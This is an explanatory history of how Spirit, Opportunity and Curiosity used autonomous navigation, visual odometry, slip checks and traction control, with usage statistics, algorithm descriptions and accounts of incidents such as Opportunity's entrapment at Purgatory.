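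Biesiadecki and colleagues write that a rover can "veto" a command that looks too risky. Janet Vertesi, a sociologist who observed the team at work, describes in *Seeing Like a Rover* (2015) how scientists and engineers acted out the rover's movements with their own bodies to work out what it could see or reach, and talked a plan through until everyone could accept it. Zara Mirmalek, who studied the first months of the mission, describes in *Making Time on Mars* (2020) the strain on people who had to work by the Martian clock. That strain is relevant when comparing the demands of a directed drive with those of AutoNav. The planning day was 16 hours long at first. Once the teams moved back to ordinary office hours, they had between 5 and 10 hours for the whole plan, but by then they had better tools and a year of practice.

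Software bugs also made work for the planners. JPL had only three years to develop the rovers, and a vehicle for testing the driving software was not ready until a few months before launch. The tests concentrated on level ground, and several faults appeared only when Spirit began to climb. One affected the command that steers the rover to a waypoint. On a slope, Spirit would shuffle back and forth near its goal, and once it slid away from it. The planners replaced the command with their own sequence, called "Tricky Drive", which worked out whether the goal lay ahead, left or right and picked a suitable arc. JPL built a 25-degree test slope, corrected the software and sent a new version, which Spirit began using in March 2005. The planners then went back to the onboard command, which could now use visual odometry as well.

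### How far the rovers steered themselves

Maimone, Biesiadecki and colleagues added up the distance each rover had driven in each mode by August 15, 2005. These distances are the rovers' own estimates, which tend to be too high when the wheels slip.

| Driving mode | Spirit | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Directed along a fixed path | 451 m | 1,973 m |
| Steering to a waypoint without looking for hazards | 2,196 m | 1,911 m |
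| Visual odometry without hazard checks | 789 m | 682 m |
| Guarded moves | 36 m | 117 m |
| AutoNav | 1,318 m | 1,262 m |

How much of Spirit's driving was autonomous depends heavily on the definition, as the second row shows. In that mode the rover corrected its own heading toward a waypoint and could drive almost as fast as in a directed drive, but it did not check the ground ahead. The paper counts every mode except the first as partly autonomous, which would make Spirit's driving 91% autonomous. AutoNav, the only mode in which software both looked for hazards and steered around them, accounts for 27%.

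By August 2005, the two rovers had driven 2,580 meters with AutoNav, about 24% of their total distance. Biesiadecki and colleagues give a larger figure for driving with autonomous hazard avoidance, more than 2,700 meters by May 2005. The figures agree if the larger one includes guarded moves, which bring the August total to 2,733 meters, and if the rovers used AutoNav little that summer.

The figure of less than 7% for Spirit, Opportunity and Curiosity together covers much more driving, so it can be consistent with this if the rovers used AutoNav much less after 2005 than before. By the end of their missions, Spirit had driven 7.7 kilometers and Opportunity 45.2, according to NASA JPL's *MER Surface Navigation*. The 2,580 meters that AutoNav had steered by August 2005 are about 5% of that combined distance.

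Spirit drove itself much less after mid-June 2004. By then, Maimone, Johnson and colleagues report, it had driven 3,405 meters, 1,253 of them autonomously. Over the next 14 months it drove about 1,400 more, only about 100 of them autonomously. Over the same period, Opportunity's autonomous total rose from 224 meters to more than 1,200. Both rovers had the same software with the same record, but Spirit had reached the Columbia Hills, where it needed visual odometry on nearly every drive, which left too little time for AutoNav. Opportunity had climbed out of a crater and was crossing open plains.

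Spirit's planners almost stopped using AutoNav in the rover's second year, although it had kept both rovers safe over the whole distance it had driven them, and JPL credits it with getting Spirit to the hills 50% faster. This counts against the idea that planners used AutoNav more as they came to trust it. The change in terrain explains the drop better. Terrain probably also explains much of the later decline, since Opportunity drove about 39 of the 42 kilometers that the two rovers covered after August 2005, and people could see a long way across its plains.

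### A better route planner

The failure on sol 108 came from how GESTALT scored possible paths. It gave paths through the rocks low scores for safety, and wide paths around them low scores for leading away from the goal. Its map was only a few meters across, so it could not calculate that a long detour would be the better route. In 2005, JPL began adding a route planner called Field D*, from Carnegie Mellon University.

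Field D* works on a larger map in which each square has a difficulty score. It finds the route from the rover to the goal with the lowest total score, and it can update that route during a drive when new pictures change the map. GESTALT still checked for hazards close to the rover. Together, the two programs let a rover plan a path to a spot 50 meters away, instead of one or two steps ahead, according to NASA's *Rovers Get New Driving Capability*.

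*Advanced Robotics Technology Infusion to the NASA Mars Exploration Rover (MER) Project* (Hayati, Rankin and colleagues, 2007) describes how JPL tested the new software. Engineers spent nine months writing it and testing its parts, then about three more running the complete flight software through old and new tests to make sure nothing had stopped working. They accepted some remaining bugs that operators could work around. A month of realistic rehearsals followed. The rovers started running the new version in September 2006, and trials on Mars could begin.

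The team planned five trials of Field D*, each riskier than the one before. In the first, the planner ran during an ordinary AutoNav drive without affecting the steering, so engineers could compare its choices with what the rover did. The second used ground without hazards, the third used ground with hazards, and the fourth was to be a drive of more than 25 meters. Opportunity ran the first test on sol 1014, at the end of November 2006. In February 2007, the software drove the rover near the rim of Victoria Crater, as GPS Daily's *First Test Of New Autonomous Capability On Mars Is Promising* (2007) reported. Managers had chosen a clear area and marked an imaginary zone as off limits, which tested the planner without a real obstacle.

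In the third trial, on sol 1160 in April 2007, Opportunity drove 15.8 meters, passing a small crater. The planners had marked the crater and some tall rocks as keep-out zones, and the rover also avoided unmarked rocks 10 to 15 centimeters high. NASA's *D-Star Panorama by Opportunity (False Color)* describes this as the most autonomous drive by any Mars rover up to then.

All three trials succeeded, but they took five months. The team fitted them in where they would least disturb the science. Spirit could not take part because one of its wheels no longer turned, but a success on Opportunity would clear the software for Spirit as well. Opportunity was working beside a large crater, so the engineers allowed driving tests only when it was heading away from the rim.

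Hayati and colleagues expected most AutoNav drives to use Field D* after the trials. That may have happened, but the rovers made few AutoNav drives after that point. The developers' account, published in 2009, covers five fully autonomous runs on Mars, and JPL's summary of the mission describes Field D* as a successful demonstration on Opportunity. Field D* became a standard part of autonomous driving only on Curiosity.

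### Tracking a target on the way to it

The 2006 software also included visual target tracking, which addressed errors in measuring the distance to a target. When scientists picked a rock 10 meters away, the rover's stereo cameras could misjudge its distance by as much as 40 centimeters. Even a rover that measured its own movement perfectly could end up off by that much, leaving the chosen spot out of the arm's reach. Teams usually had the rover stop short and send pictures to Earth, then finished the approach on another sol.

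With target tracking, the software stored a small picture of the rock, looked for the same pattern in new pictures after each step, and enlarged the stored picture to match as the rover came closer. It then corrected its estimate of the rock's position and steered toward the rock, aiming to finish within a few centimeters of it. Planners could combine tracking with directed driving, AutoNav or visual odometry.

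In the first of three planned trials, on sol 992 in November 2006, the software again did not steer. It tracked a rock 7 centimeters wide through eight pictures while Opportunity drove as its planners had directed. In the second trial, in February 2007, the software steered Opportunity from about 10 meters away from a rock to within 2 meters of it in 15 steps, and kept track of the rock in all 18 pictures. The third trial had not yet taken place when Hayati and colleagues wrote their paper.

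The same update contained software for spotting clouds and dust devils, and a program called AutoPlace, which could put an instrument on a rock without waiting for people to check that the arm would clear the ground. In its first six attempts across the two rovers, AutoPlace moved the arm three times. In the other three, it left the arm folded, twice because of gaps in the stereo data and once because someone had entered a wrong setting. Its designers had programmed it to treat any space the cameras could not see as an obstacle, since a collision could have ended the mission.

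Target tracking and Field D* both became part of Curiosity's flight software. When Curiosity landed in 2012, Spirit had stopped communicating two years earlier, and Opportunity was still driving.

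## Visual odometry: from optional extra to safety system, 2004 to 2007

Spirit and Opportunity normally counted wheel turns to estimate how far they had driven, and used gyroscopes and accelerometers to track their heading and tilt. JPL wanted this estimate to drift by no more than 10% over a 100-meter drive. The error was much smaller on firm, level ground, at about 3% for Spirit over two kilometers of plains. On sand and slopes the wheels slipped, and the estimate could be badly wrong.

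Two weeks after landing, Opportunity slipped on its first attempt to climb the wall of its crater. Its wheels turned four times, enough to cover 320 centimeters, and its computer recorded that it had reached the target, but the rover had moved only 160 centimeters.

At first, planners dealt with slip by predicting it. Engineers had driven a copy of the rover on a tilting platform covered with 15 centimeters of dry sand and charted how far it slipped at each angle. According to Mars Daily's *Slip Sliding Away On The Red Planet* (2004), a rover commanded to drive one meter up a 20-degree slope would advance only 10 centimeters. Planners therefore commanded longer drives uphill and shorter ones downhill. The charts matched the crater's sand surprisingly well, but they did not cover mixtures of sand and rock, or most diagonal routes across a slope. In those conditions, the team sometimes needed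 several days to reach a target a few meters away.

Visual odometry let the rover measure slip instead.

### How the software measures movement

The method grew out of robotics research at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1980s. Maimone, Cheng and Matthies, in *Two Years of Visual Odometry on the Mars Exploration Rovers*, describe the version that flew:

1. The rover takes a pair of pictures with the navigation cameras on its mast. The software looks for corners, small patches where the brightness changes sharply in more than one direction, because they are easy to find again. It lays a grid over the left picture and considers only the strongest corner in each cell, so that the chosen points are spread out.
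2. It finds each corner in the right picture and calculates the point's position in three dimensions. The lines of sight from the two cameras should meet at the point. If they miss each other by too much, the software drops the point.
3. The rover drives a short step, usually no more than 75 centimeters, and takes a second pair of pictures. The software uses the wheel-based estimate to predict where each point should now appear, searches nearby, and calculates its new position.
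4. Points fixed to the ground should stay the same distance from one another, so the software drops any that do not.
5. It removes remaining bad matches with a method called RANSAC, short for random sample consensus. It picks about six points at random, calculates the movement that fits them best, and counts how many of the other points agree with that movement to within about half a pixel. It repeats this a fixed number of times and keeps the movement with the most support, along with the points that agree with it.
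6. It uses those points to make a final, more careful estimate.

The quick calculation in step 5 is a weighted least-squares fit. The software looks for the rotation R and the shift T that make this sum as small as possible:

M(R, T) = Σⱼ wⱼ |qⱼ − (R pⱼ + T)|²

Here j numbers the points, and Σⱼ means adding up over all of them. The position of point j relative to the rover is pⱼ before the step and qⱼ after it. R is a 3-by-3 matrix that describes a turn, and T is a shift in three dimensions. R pⱼ + T is therefore where point j should be after the step if R and T are right, and the vertical bars give the distance between that place and the measured one. The weight wⱼ is larger for points whose positions are known more precisely:

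wⱼ = 1 / (det Aⱼ + det Bⱼ)

The covariance matrices Aⱼ and Bⱼ describe the uncertainty in pⱼ and qⱼ. The determinant of each matrix, written det, is a single number that grows with the volume of space in which the point might lie.

Suppose the rover drives straight ahead. One rock now appears 20 centimeters closer and another 25, and the first measurement gets four times the weight of the second. The best estimate of the distance traveled is (4 × 20 + 25) / 5, or 21 centimeters. If the wheels turned far enough to cover 50 centimeters, the slip was 58%.

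A single weight per point ignores the direction of the error. Stereo cameras measure a rock's distance much less precisely than its sideways position. The final estimate therefore replaces wⱼ with a full matrix, so that an error along the line of sight counts for less than an equal error sideways. The software has to solve this version by repeated approximation, which took an average of six to eight rounds on Mars.

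If the software did not converge (settle on an answer), or if too few points remained, the rover kept the wheel-based estimate.

### Tests on Earth

Earlier versions of the software had run on several research robots, typically with errors within 2% of the distance driven. JPL's Rocky 8 rover then drove 24 meters in the Mars Yard and 29 meters on slopes of loose sand in the California desert. Engineers checked its position with a surveying instrument accurate to about 2 millimeters. The error was under 2.5% in the Mars Yard and under 1.5% in the desert.

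They also tested a stripped-down copy of Spirit and Opportunity in an indoor sandbox. It drove 2.45 meters in 35-centimeter steps over six rocks, each less than 20 centimeters high. The wheel-based estimate exceeded the 10% error limit after 1.4 meters. Visual odometry's error stayed below 1% of the distance, even with slip of up to 85%. The engineers held the rover in place during the last step, which exaggerated the wheel-based error there.

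This test was weaker evidence than it looks. It used the wide-angle hazard cameras, and Maimone and colleagues later found that these had done well indoors largely because the software was tracking features on the walls. On Mars there were no walls to track, and features on the ground ahead of the rover changed size too much between pictures for the software to follow. The rovers used the navigation cameras instead.

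### Why planners seldom used it at first

JPL had included visual odometry in the flight software "as an option", according to *Computer Vision on Mars* (Matthies, Maimone and colleagues, 2007). The team verified and validated it, but left it out of the operational readiness tests, the rehearsals before landing, because the mission plan did not depend on it. As a result, the planners had not practiced with it when the rovers landed.

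Visual odometry was also slow. Each step took nearly three minutes on average, and a directed drive could cover six meters in that time. The calculation took only 21 seconds on the same processor when nothing else was running, but on Mars it shared that processor with dozens of other tasks. Opportunity had little time to spare in its first weeks because a heater on its arm had stuck on. The heater drained power overnight and kept the arm too hot to use until 11:30 in the morning, and the rover could not drive until it had folded the arm away.

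On sol 19, Opportunity's planners tested the visual odometry software by having it calculate the rover's movement without changing the position estimate. They then used it on sols 36, 40 and 45, when the rover paused mid-drive to photograph a target whose coordinates they had supplied. Biesiadecki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2005) report in *Mars Exploration Rover Surface Operations: Driving Opportunity at Meridiani Planum* that the pointing was perfect. These were sensible first uses because a mistake would probably have meant only a missed picture.

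### Inside Endurance Crater

Opportunity drove into Endurance, a crater about 130 meters across, on sol 133 and stayed until sol 312. It used visual odometry on almost every drive there. Over one 19-meter stretch, the position estimated from wheel turns ended up nearly 5 meters from the one corrected by visual odometry. On sol 304, the rover drove 8.7 meters across and up a slope of 20 to 24 degrees and stopped with its target within reach of the arm. Much shorter approaches had taken the team several days earlier in the mission.

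The keep-out zones that planners drew around hazards such as rocks and soft sand also depended on visual odometry. The rover's commands needed its real position to check whether it was too close to a zone, and wheel odometry could show the rover on course while it was sliding toward a rock.

The team relied on such position checks near Wopmay, a rock 1.5 meters long that lay downhill from loose sand. Between sols 249 and 265, Opportunity repeatedly slid toward it. The planners had intended drives to end early if the rover came too close, and several did.

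By March 2005 both rovers had used visual odometry many times:

| | Spirit | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|
| Sols with driving | 184 | 172 |
| Sols with visual odometry | 52 | 75 |
| Steps measured | 609 | 875 |
| Steps on which the software converged | 590 (97%) | 828 (95%) |
| Average number of points tracked | 73 | 87 |
| Average tilt of the rover | 14.6° | 18.0° |

Most failures happened because the rover had moved too far between pictures or the ground had too little texture. The software measured its highest slip, 125%, on sol 206, when Spirit tried to climb a slope of more than 25 degrees and slid backward by a quarter of the distance its wheels turned.

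However, the software could converge on a wrong answer. On sols 137 and 141, just after Opportunity entered Endurance, it converged on impossible movements, which it had never done in testing. A wrong setting had let it choose points crowded into one small flat area. Engineers changed the setting, and the planners kept using the software. On sol 235 it tracked the rover's own shadow, which had more usable features than the two rocks in view. Because the shadow moves with the rover, tracking it hides the rover's movement. After that, planners had to consider where the shadow would fall.

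The flight software of February 2005 added limits that planners could set, using what they knew about the terrain, to catch such errors. They could cap the size of a measured movement, its extent along each horizontal axis, and the change in the rover's tilt or heading. On steep ground they could also limit how far the movement departed from straight downhill, the direction a slipping rover should slide. The software rejected any result outside the limits and counted it as a failure, and planners could set how many failures to allow.

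### Slip checks

In December 2004, on sol 339, a rock the size of a potato jammed Spirit's right rear wheel. It had been under the soil, and the wheel dug it up. Getting it out took a week. Afterwards the planners began using visual odometry for a second purpose. They let the rover drive several meters without it, then measured one short step to see whether the wheels still had grip. This is a slip check, and the calculation is simple:

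slip = 1 − (distance moved ÷ distance commanded)

Energy Daily reported a case from June 2005 in which Opportunity's planners commanded two 25-centimeter arcs and set a slip limit of 30%. The rover moved 17.1 centimeters on the first arc, a slip of 32%, and did not attempt the second.

Slip checks needed far less computing than continuous visual odometry. If a check took three minutes, the rover could drive five meters and check for slip in about five and a half minutes, a speed of roughly 55 meters an hour. Measuring every step limited it to about 10 meters an hour.

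Choosing the limit was difficult. Spirit's planners tested a related check, which stopped the rover if it took too many steps without making enough progress. According to Biesiadecki, Leger and Maimone, the planners first set it to stop the rover at 40% slip, but that was too sensitive for the hills, so they raised the limit to catch slip close to 100%. On sol 454, in April 2005, Spirit stopped after detecting more than 90% slip. Its wheels had already sunk by nearly half their height, and several rocks were about to fall into them. The planners had the rover retreat and found another way up the hill.

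### Purgatory

Meanwhile, after Opportunity left Endurance, it drove 100 to 224 meters on each of 15 sols in four months, and its planners rarely used visual odometry. The plains were nearly flat, and the rover had crossed dozens of sand ripples without trouble.

On April 26, 2005, sol 446, Opportunity drove into a ripple about a third of a meter high and 2.5 meters wide, which the team later named Purgatory. The planners had commanded a directed drive of 90 meters, but the rover got stuck after nearly 40. Its wheels kept turning, enough to cover another 50 meters on firm ground, and dug in more than 10 centimeters deep, according to JPL's *Looking Back at 'Purgatory Dune'* (2005). The checks running during the drive covered conditions such as excessive tilt and stalled motors, but none compared the wheels' rotation with the rover's actual movement.

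Steve Squyres, the scientist in charge of the rovers' instruments, said in Leonard David's *A Mars Rover's Great Escape* that "blind driving seemed appropriate in this terrain" because Opportunity had safely crossed so many other dunes. Spirit's planners had been using slip checks for about four months, and Spirit had stopped itself on its sandy slope less than two weeks earlier. Opportunity's planners could have used the checks too, but they did not think their plain was dangerous enough to need them.

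Engineers spent more than two weeks testing escape methods on Earth before they moved the rover. They then commanded two meters of wheel rotation at a time and used visual odometry to check how far the rover had moved. They reversed the usual rule, so the rover continued if it had barely moved. If it had moved noticeably, or if the software failed to converge, it stopped so that the team could look at the ripple again. The sand had almost no features for the software to follow, so the planners pointed the cameras at the rover's own wheel tracks.

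Between sols 463 and 483, slip ranged from 98.9% to 99.5%. On sol 484 the software failed to converge three times because the rover had moved too far between pictures, and the drive stopped. Opportunity was free, 39 sols after it got stuck. Its wheels had turned enough to drive 192 meters but had moved it only one meter, according to JPL's *NASA's Opportunity Rover Rolls Free on Mars*.

The escape also gave JPL a rare chance to test visual odometry's accuracy on Mars. On eight of those sols, engineers compared the rover's estimates with measurements from sharper pictures processed on Earth. The average error per step was 2 millimeters or less. But the rover moved no more than 7 centimeters on any of the eight sols, so the comparison is weak evidence of accuracy on long drives.

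From then on Opportunity crossed sand in segments, at first no longer than five meters, with a 20-centimeter slip check after each. On sol 603 the planners wanted the rover to cover 45 meters. *Opportunity Backs Out Of Potentially Sticky Situation* (2005) reports that the check after the first segment measured 44.5% slip, above the 40% limit, and the drive ended. The left front wheel had sunk only about 5 centimeters, according to SpaceDaily, and two sols later the rover backed onto solid rock. "It slows us down, but it's safer," the rover driver Scott Maxwell told SpaceRef. For further protection, the team also began routing drives along the troughs between ripples.

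Slip checks did not keep the rovers out of sand altogether. At the end of May 2006, Opportunity partly buried its rear wheels while repositioning itself in a trough. It ended the drive on its own, and its front wheels dug in only slightly, according to The Planetary Society's *Mars Exploration Rovers Update*. A few days later, *Mars rover opportunity hits rough sand* (2006) reported almost 24 meters of wheel spin, a figure that may include attempts to drive out. A slip check detects slipping only after the rover has driven onto the sand, so it can limit how far the wheels dig in but can't keep the rover off the sand. Spirit got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never got out, despite months of effort. According to *Planetary Exploration 3.0* (Ono, Selva and colleagues, 2026), recovering a rover from a sand trap still takes extensive work by people on Earth.

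### What changed the planners' minds

JPL had measured errors of around 2% on research robots before the landing, but these results did not persuade the planners to use visual odometry, and the software sat unused for Opportunity's first weeks. Maimone and colleagues attribute its limited use to unfamiliarity at first and to its slowness later. The trial on sol 19 and the three photographs dealt with the unfamiliarity. On the slopes of Endurance, the planners accepted three minutes a step because the rover could reach in one sol a target that might otherwise have taken several.

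The planners' response to the faults on sols 137 and 141 is good evidence that they trusted the software. They corrected a setting and kept using the software instead of going back to predicting slip from charts. The charts were an unattractive alternative, though, because they did not cover much of the ground in the crater.

Purgatory explains only why visual odometry spread to flat sand. It can't have done much to raise the planners' opinion of the software, which was not running when the rover got stuck, but it did change their opinion of the ripples. Planners had adopted visual odometry for measuring position because it helped them reach targets, whereas slip checks became standard on both rovers only after an accident. Slip checks were also quick enough to use on long drives. If the only option had been to measure every step, the team would have had to choose between driving very slowly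 across the plains and risking another Purgatory.

By 2007, according to Matthies and colleagues, the rovers used visual odometry wherever serious slipping or sinking was possible. People still had to choose where to point the cameras, and Opportunity often drove backward so that its cameras could see its tracks. *Perception-aware Autonomous Mast Motion Planning for Planetary Exploration Rovers* (2019) reports that operators were still pointing the cameras by hand on smooth ground.

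Perseverance's faster image processing later removed most of the time penalty of visual odometry, but Curiosity still had to limit how often it took measurements. During autonomous drives, Curiosity could check for slip about every 10 meters, according to *Overcoming the Challenges of Solar Rover Autonomy* (2018).

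## Curiosity: why autonomous driving stayed rare, 2012 to 2026

Curiosity landed in Gale Crater in August 2012. It weighed about 900 kilograms, far more than Spirit or Opportunity, but much of its driving software came from them, including the basic drive commands, the GESTALT method of rating terrain, the Field D* route planner, visual target tracking and visual odometry, which had been improved.

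JPL had good reasons to reuse this code. Mark Maimone, who wrote the navigation software for both missions, gave a talk on how the software's success on Spirit and Opportunity had influenced later flight software, according to *CppCon Second Keynote* (2014). Years of driving on Mars had also exposed weaknesses that tests on Earth had missed. After Opportunity got stuck at Purgatory, for example, engineers added a check on the wheel motors' average current, and Curiosity received a refined version. On sol 672, Curiosity's wheels began to dig in while it was driving without continuous visual odometry. The current check triggered a slip measurement, which stopped the drive, and the team recovered in one sol, compared with the five weeks Opportunity had needed.

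### The first autonomous drives

Curiosity drove little in its first year because it had landed close to rocks that the scientists wanted to study. Then a memory fault forced the team to switch to the backup computer on sol 201. That computer used a different set of cameras, whose pointing shifted with temperature, so the software could not match enough points between the left and right pictures. Engineers calculated a separate camera model for every degree from −60 to +20 °C. This made AutoNav and visual odometry available again on sol 335, according to *Mars Curiosity Rover Mobility Trends During the First Seven Years* by Rankin, Maimone and colleagues.

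By then the rover had started its drive of about 8.5 kilometers to Mount Sharp, the mountain in the middle of the crater. On sol 372 AutoNav chose part of the route over ground that operators had already judged safe. The test "went perfectly", according to *Curiosity update* (Herkenhoff, 2013), and the team could use AutoNav for up to 90 minutes the next time. On sol 376 the rover came to a dip whose floor the drivers could not see. They directed the rover to the edge and marked an end point on the far side. AutoNav found a path for the 10 meters in between, out of 43 meters driven that day, according to JPL's *NASA's Mars Curiosity Debuts Autonomous Navigation* (2013). In October the rover completed its first two-day autonomous drive, Carnegie Mellon University's Robotics Institute (2013) reported.

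Curiosity's drivers took four sols to move autonomous driving from safe ground to unseen ground. The Field D* trials on Opportunity had taken five months, but by 2013 the drivers knew the software and had a long distance to cover.

### How little the rover used AutoNav

By April 14, 2022, Curiosity had driven 1,116.7 meters with AutoNav, according to Rankin and colleagues' account of Perseverance's rapid traverse. Curiosity's total distance passed 29 kilometers that year, so AutoNav's share was about 4%. *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* reports that Opportunity had driven 2.4 kilometers autonomously.

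Robotics Center reported in February 2026 that about 6.2% of Curiosity's driving had been autonomous. Curiosity had driven 35 kilometers by August 2025, so that would be about 2.2 kilometers, nearly twice the 2022 figure but still a small share of the total. Either the team used AutoNav much more after 2022, or the later count includes modes that the earlier one left out, such as guarded driving.

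As on Spirit, planners mostly used AutoNav to extend drives. Curiosity's longest drive in its first seven years, 142.5 meters on sol 665, ended with 25 meters of AutoNav. The rover stopped when it reached the time limit the planners had set.

### Wheel damage

On sol 490, in December 2013, photographs showed far more damage to Curiosity's aluminum wheels than the team had expected. The rover had driven only 4.6 kilometers of its 20-kilometer design goal. The thin skin between the raised treads, called grousers, was cracked and punctured. *Assessing Mars Curiosity Rover Wheel Damage* (Rankin, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that by August 2021 four grousers had broken and 28 more were at risk.

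Small, pointed rocks set firmly in the ground caused the damage. Curiosity's software turned all six wheels at constant speeds suited to flat ground. A wheel climbing a rock had farther to travel than the others, so it fell behind, and the other five pushed it into the rock's point.

At first the team limited drives to 20 meters per sol, and people checked the ground for every step. *These Wheels Are Made for Arc-ing* describes this as too much work to continue for long. Tests in the Mars Yard suggested that driving backward put less force on the wheels, so from sol 546 Curiosity often drove in reverse. But it had to turn around at the start of these drives, and again at the end to photograph the ground ahead. The extra turning also wore the wheels, and the damage rate did not change, so the team largely gave up driving backward on sol 671. Mapping the worst ground from orbit and steering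 around it worked better.

Wheel damage gave planners less reason to use AutoNav. They could already see as far as the 20-meter limit, so they had little need for it within that distance. AutoNav also still judged only the shape of the ground, now in squares 40 centimeters wide, and a small rock barely changes the height of such a square, however sharp it is. People could recognize the dangerous ground in pictures, so they had reason to keep choosing the path themselves. Where a drive had to cross a small hidden patch, planners sometimes used a guarded drive instead of AutoNav, so that the rover would stop at a hazard rather than look for another way around.

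The third was a precaution the team took in response to the wheel damage. It gave AutoNav much the same strict limit on steps in the ground that had blocked safe routes for Spirit and Opportunity until April 2004. On sol 677, Curiosity's AutoNav rated a ridge as impassable, turned sharply to avoid it, ended up too close to continue, and stopped 36.8 meters short of the goal. The stricter limit made AutoNav stop more readily, but AutoNav still did not detect small sharp rocks.

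### Slow steps and short drives

With AutoNav pausing for two minutes at each one-meter step, Curiosity would cover about 25 meters an hour, or about 37 meters in the 90 minutes allowed in August 2013. Without AutoNav, but with slip measured at every meter, each measurement took 47 seconds, which works out to about 50 meters an hour. A directed drive with neither AutoNav nor slip checks could cover about 150 meters an hour.

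AutoNav also used the same cameras as visual odometry, but pointed in a different direction. The rover had to stand still while it turned them, so planners typically used the two functions separately. After the sol 672 incident, Curiosity tried to cross rippled sand in Hidden Valley. On sol 710 its wheels turned far enough to cover 17.35 meters, but the rover moved only 7.78 meters. From then on the team preferred to measure slip at every step with visual odometry, which left less time for AutoNav.

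Most drives were short, and AutoNav added nothing when planners could already see the whole route. Curiosity attempted 738 drives in its first seven years, about one every three sols. They averaged 28.9 meters, less than Spirit's planners could typically see ahead. Curiosity's scientists often wanted to reach a nearby rock and use the arm on it, and they asked for long drives only when they wanted to skip most of the local terrain.

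The timing suggests that wheel damage weakened the case for AutoNav but was not the main reason it was rarely used. Curiosity's fastest 31 sols, in which it drove 1,553 meters, came half a year after the damage was discovered, and planners were still using AutoNav then. Software that reduced the forces on the wheels arrived in 2017, yet five years later the rover's total AutoNav distance was still only 1.1 kilometers. Throughout this period, drives were short and AutoNav's steps were slow. Rankin and colleagues did not classify drives by the scientists' goals, so nobody can say exactly how many were short for scientific reasons, but the average length makes short, science-driven drives the most convincing explanation for AutoNav's rare use.

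Faults in AutoNav explain little of why autonomous driving stayed rare. In the seven-year record, AutoNav ended at least four drives early. On two it found no safe path, on sol 677 the rover came too close to the ridge, and on sol 683 the rover turned around an obstacle and exceeded a heading limit that AutoNav did not take into account. Rankin and colleagues describe no collision. AutoNav drove too short a distance for this to be strong evidence, but a planner could have trusted it completely and still left it off.

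### Visual odometry, slow but worth the time

Planners used slow software when it measured something they could not see from Earth. More than 88% of Curiosity's driving in the first seven years used some form of visual odometry. Planners could run it at every step or only once every 20 meters, a distance based on how deep they would let the wheels sink before the rover detected it. In a third mode, the rover checked occasionally and switched to measuring every step if its tilt, motor current, turning rate or slip rose too high.

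The software produced an estimate on 20,588 of 20,682 attempts, or 99.55%, compared with 95–97% on Spirit and Opportunity in their first year. It failed mostly on sand without distinct features, and these failures ended only five drives early. Early in the mission, on sols 122 to 124, a safety check rejected one estimate each sol because it disagreed with the rover's motion sensors. Engineers found that the visual estimate was right and a setting for the sensors was wrong.

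Planners could still override the rover's automatic stops. On sol 2086 Curiosity stopped on a slope after measuring 64.8% slip. The planners raised the slip limit to 90% and tried again the next sol, but the rover slipped 98.7% and barely moved. It then backed up a meter and took another route.

### How traction control works

Wheel damage discouraged AutoNav, but it also led JPL to give the software more control over the wheels. Toupet, Biesiadecki and colleagues (2019), in *Terrain-adaptive wheel speed control on the Curiosity Mars rover*, describe a program called traction control that adjusts the speed of each wheel eight times a second. The rover has no sensors for the force on its wheels, and visual odometry gives a reading only about once a minute, so the program works from the angles of the suspension and the rover's own rotation:

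1. The program reads the gyroscopes, the steering angles and the angles of the suspension joints.
2. It estimates how fast the rover's body is moving, assuming flat ground, and works outward through the joints to find the velocity of each wheel's center. For two points A and B on the same rigid part, the rule is v_A = v_B + ω × r. Here ω is the part's rate of rotation, r is the line from B to A, and the cross product ω × r is the extra velocity that the rotation gives A.
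3. It calculates the angle at which each wheel is climbing or descending, η = −arctan(v_z / v_x), where v_x is the wheel center's forward velocity and v_z its downward velocity.
4. It calculates how fast each wheel must turn to follow that path without slipping: θ̇ = v/R − ζ. Here v is the wheel's speed along its path, R is its radius of 25 centimeters, and ζ allows for the rotation of the suspension arm that carries the motor.
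5. It sets the wheel that needs to turn fastest to its maximum speed and slows the others in proportion.

If one front wheel climbs a 30-degree face while the other five are on flat ground, it must travel 1/cos 30°, or about 1.15, times as far as the others, ignoring suspension movement. It turns at the top speed of 4.2 centimeters a second, and the others slow to about 3.6, so they no longer push it into the rock.

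The estimate in step 3 uses neither the commanded nor the measured wheel speeds. The designers accepted some loss of accuracy because basing each command on the results of the last one could have made the program unstable.

### Testing it on Earth and on Mars

JPL tested the physical effects of traction control mainly on Scarecrow, a stripped-down rover that weighs about as much on Earth as Curiosity does on Mars. Engineers laid a course of cement tiles with rocks set in them and drove the rover over it three times with traction control and three times without. Across the ground tests, traction control reduced the forces on the leading wheels by 19% and on the middle wheels by 11%.

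On another course, the left middle wheel rose off the ground and kept rising in all three trials when it had just climbed one rock and the front wheel was pressing against another. A raised wheel puts more load on the wheels still on the ground. The engineers added a routine that detects when a suspension arm is rising while one of its wheel motors draws little current, then changes the speed of the other wheel on that arm. In three more trials, the wheel came back down.

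The team sent the program to Mars as a patch hundreds of times smaller than a full software update, so they had to retest only the driving functions. Operators loaded it and checked its settings on sol 1644. The rover drove 5 meters with it on sol 1646 and 20 meters on sol 1662, and managers approved it for normal use in April 2017.

Traction control was on for more than 99% of the next 3.6 kilometers. Drives took about 10% longer, compared with the 25% that tests had predicted. The difference was under 4% when visual odometry was running, because the rover spent most of that time standing still. The motors drew 18.7% less current than over the previous 3.6 kilometers, which suggests less force on the wheels. However, the earlier stretch had more ridges, and the later one was steeper. Grousers also broke more slowly than the Mars Yard tests had predicted, but Rankin and colleagues note that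 gentler ground might partly explain this.

The team made traction control the default, and the planners' checking tool warned them if they wrote a drive without it. They switched it off mainly to photograph the wheels, which need to turn by equal amounts for the pictures, a practice that JPL's *An Algorithm Helps Protect Mars Curiosity's Wheels* (2017) also describes. After a drive timed out on sol 1786, they turned traction control off for 10 meters of similar ground and then went back to using it. Their return to it after a fault shows that they trusted it. It helped them a good deal, had only small drawbacks, and let them keep choosing the rover's path.

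### Steering with fewer turns

Traction control does not work while the rover turns on the spot, and such turns are hard on the middle wheels. JPL therefore wrote two commands that let the rover choose more of its own steering. One calculates the curve that will leave the rover facing its goal:

θ = 2 arctan(y / (x + w))

Here θ is the change in heading, x and y are the distances to the goal ahead and to the side, and w is how far short of the goal the rover should stop. If the goal is 2 meters ahead and 25 centimeters to the right, and the rover should stop half a meter short, θ is about 11 degrees. The other command drives the rover along a curve that planners have chosen but stops when the rover faces the goal. In a simulated approach to a waypoint, the two commands cut the movement of the steering motors by 91%.

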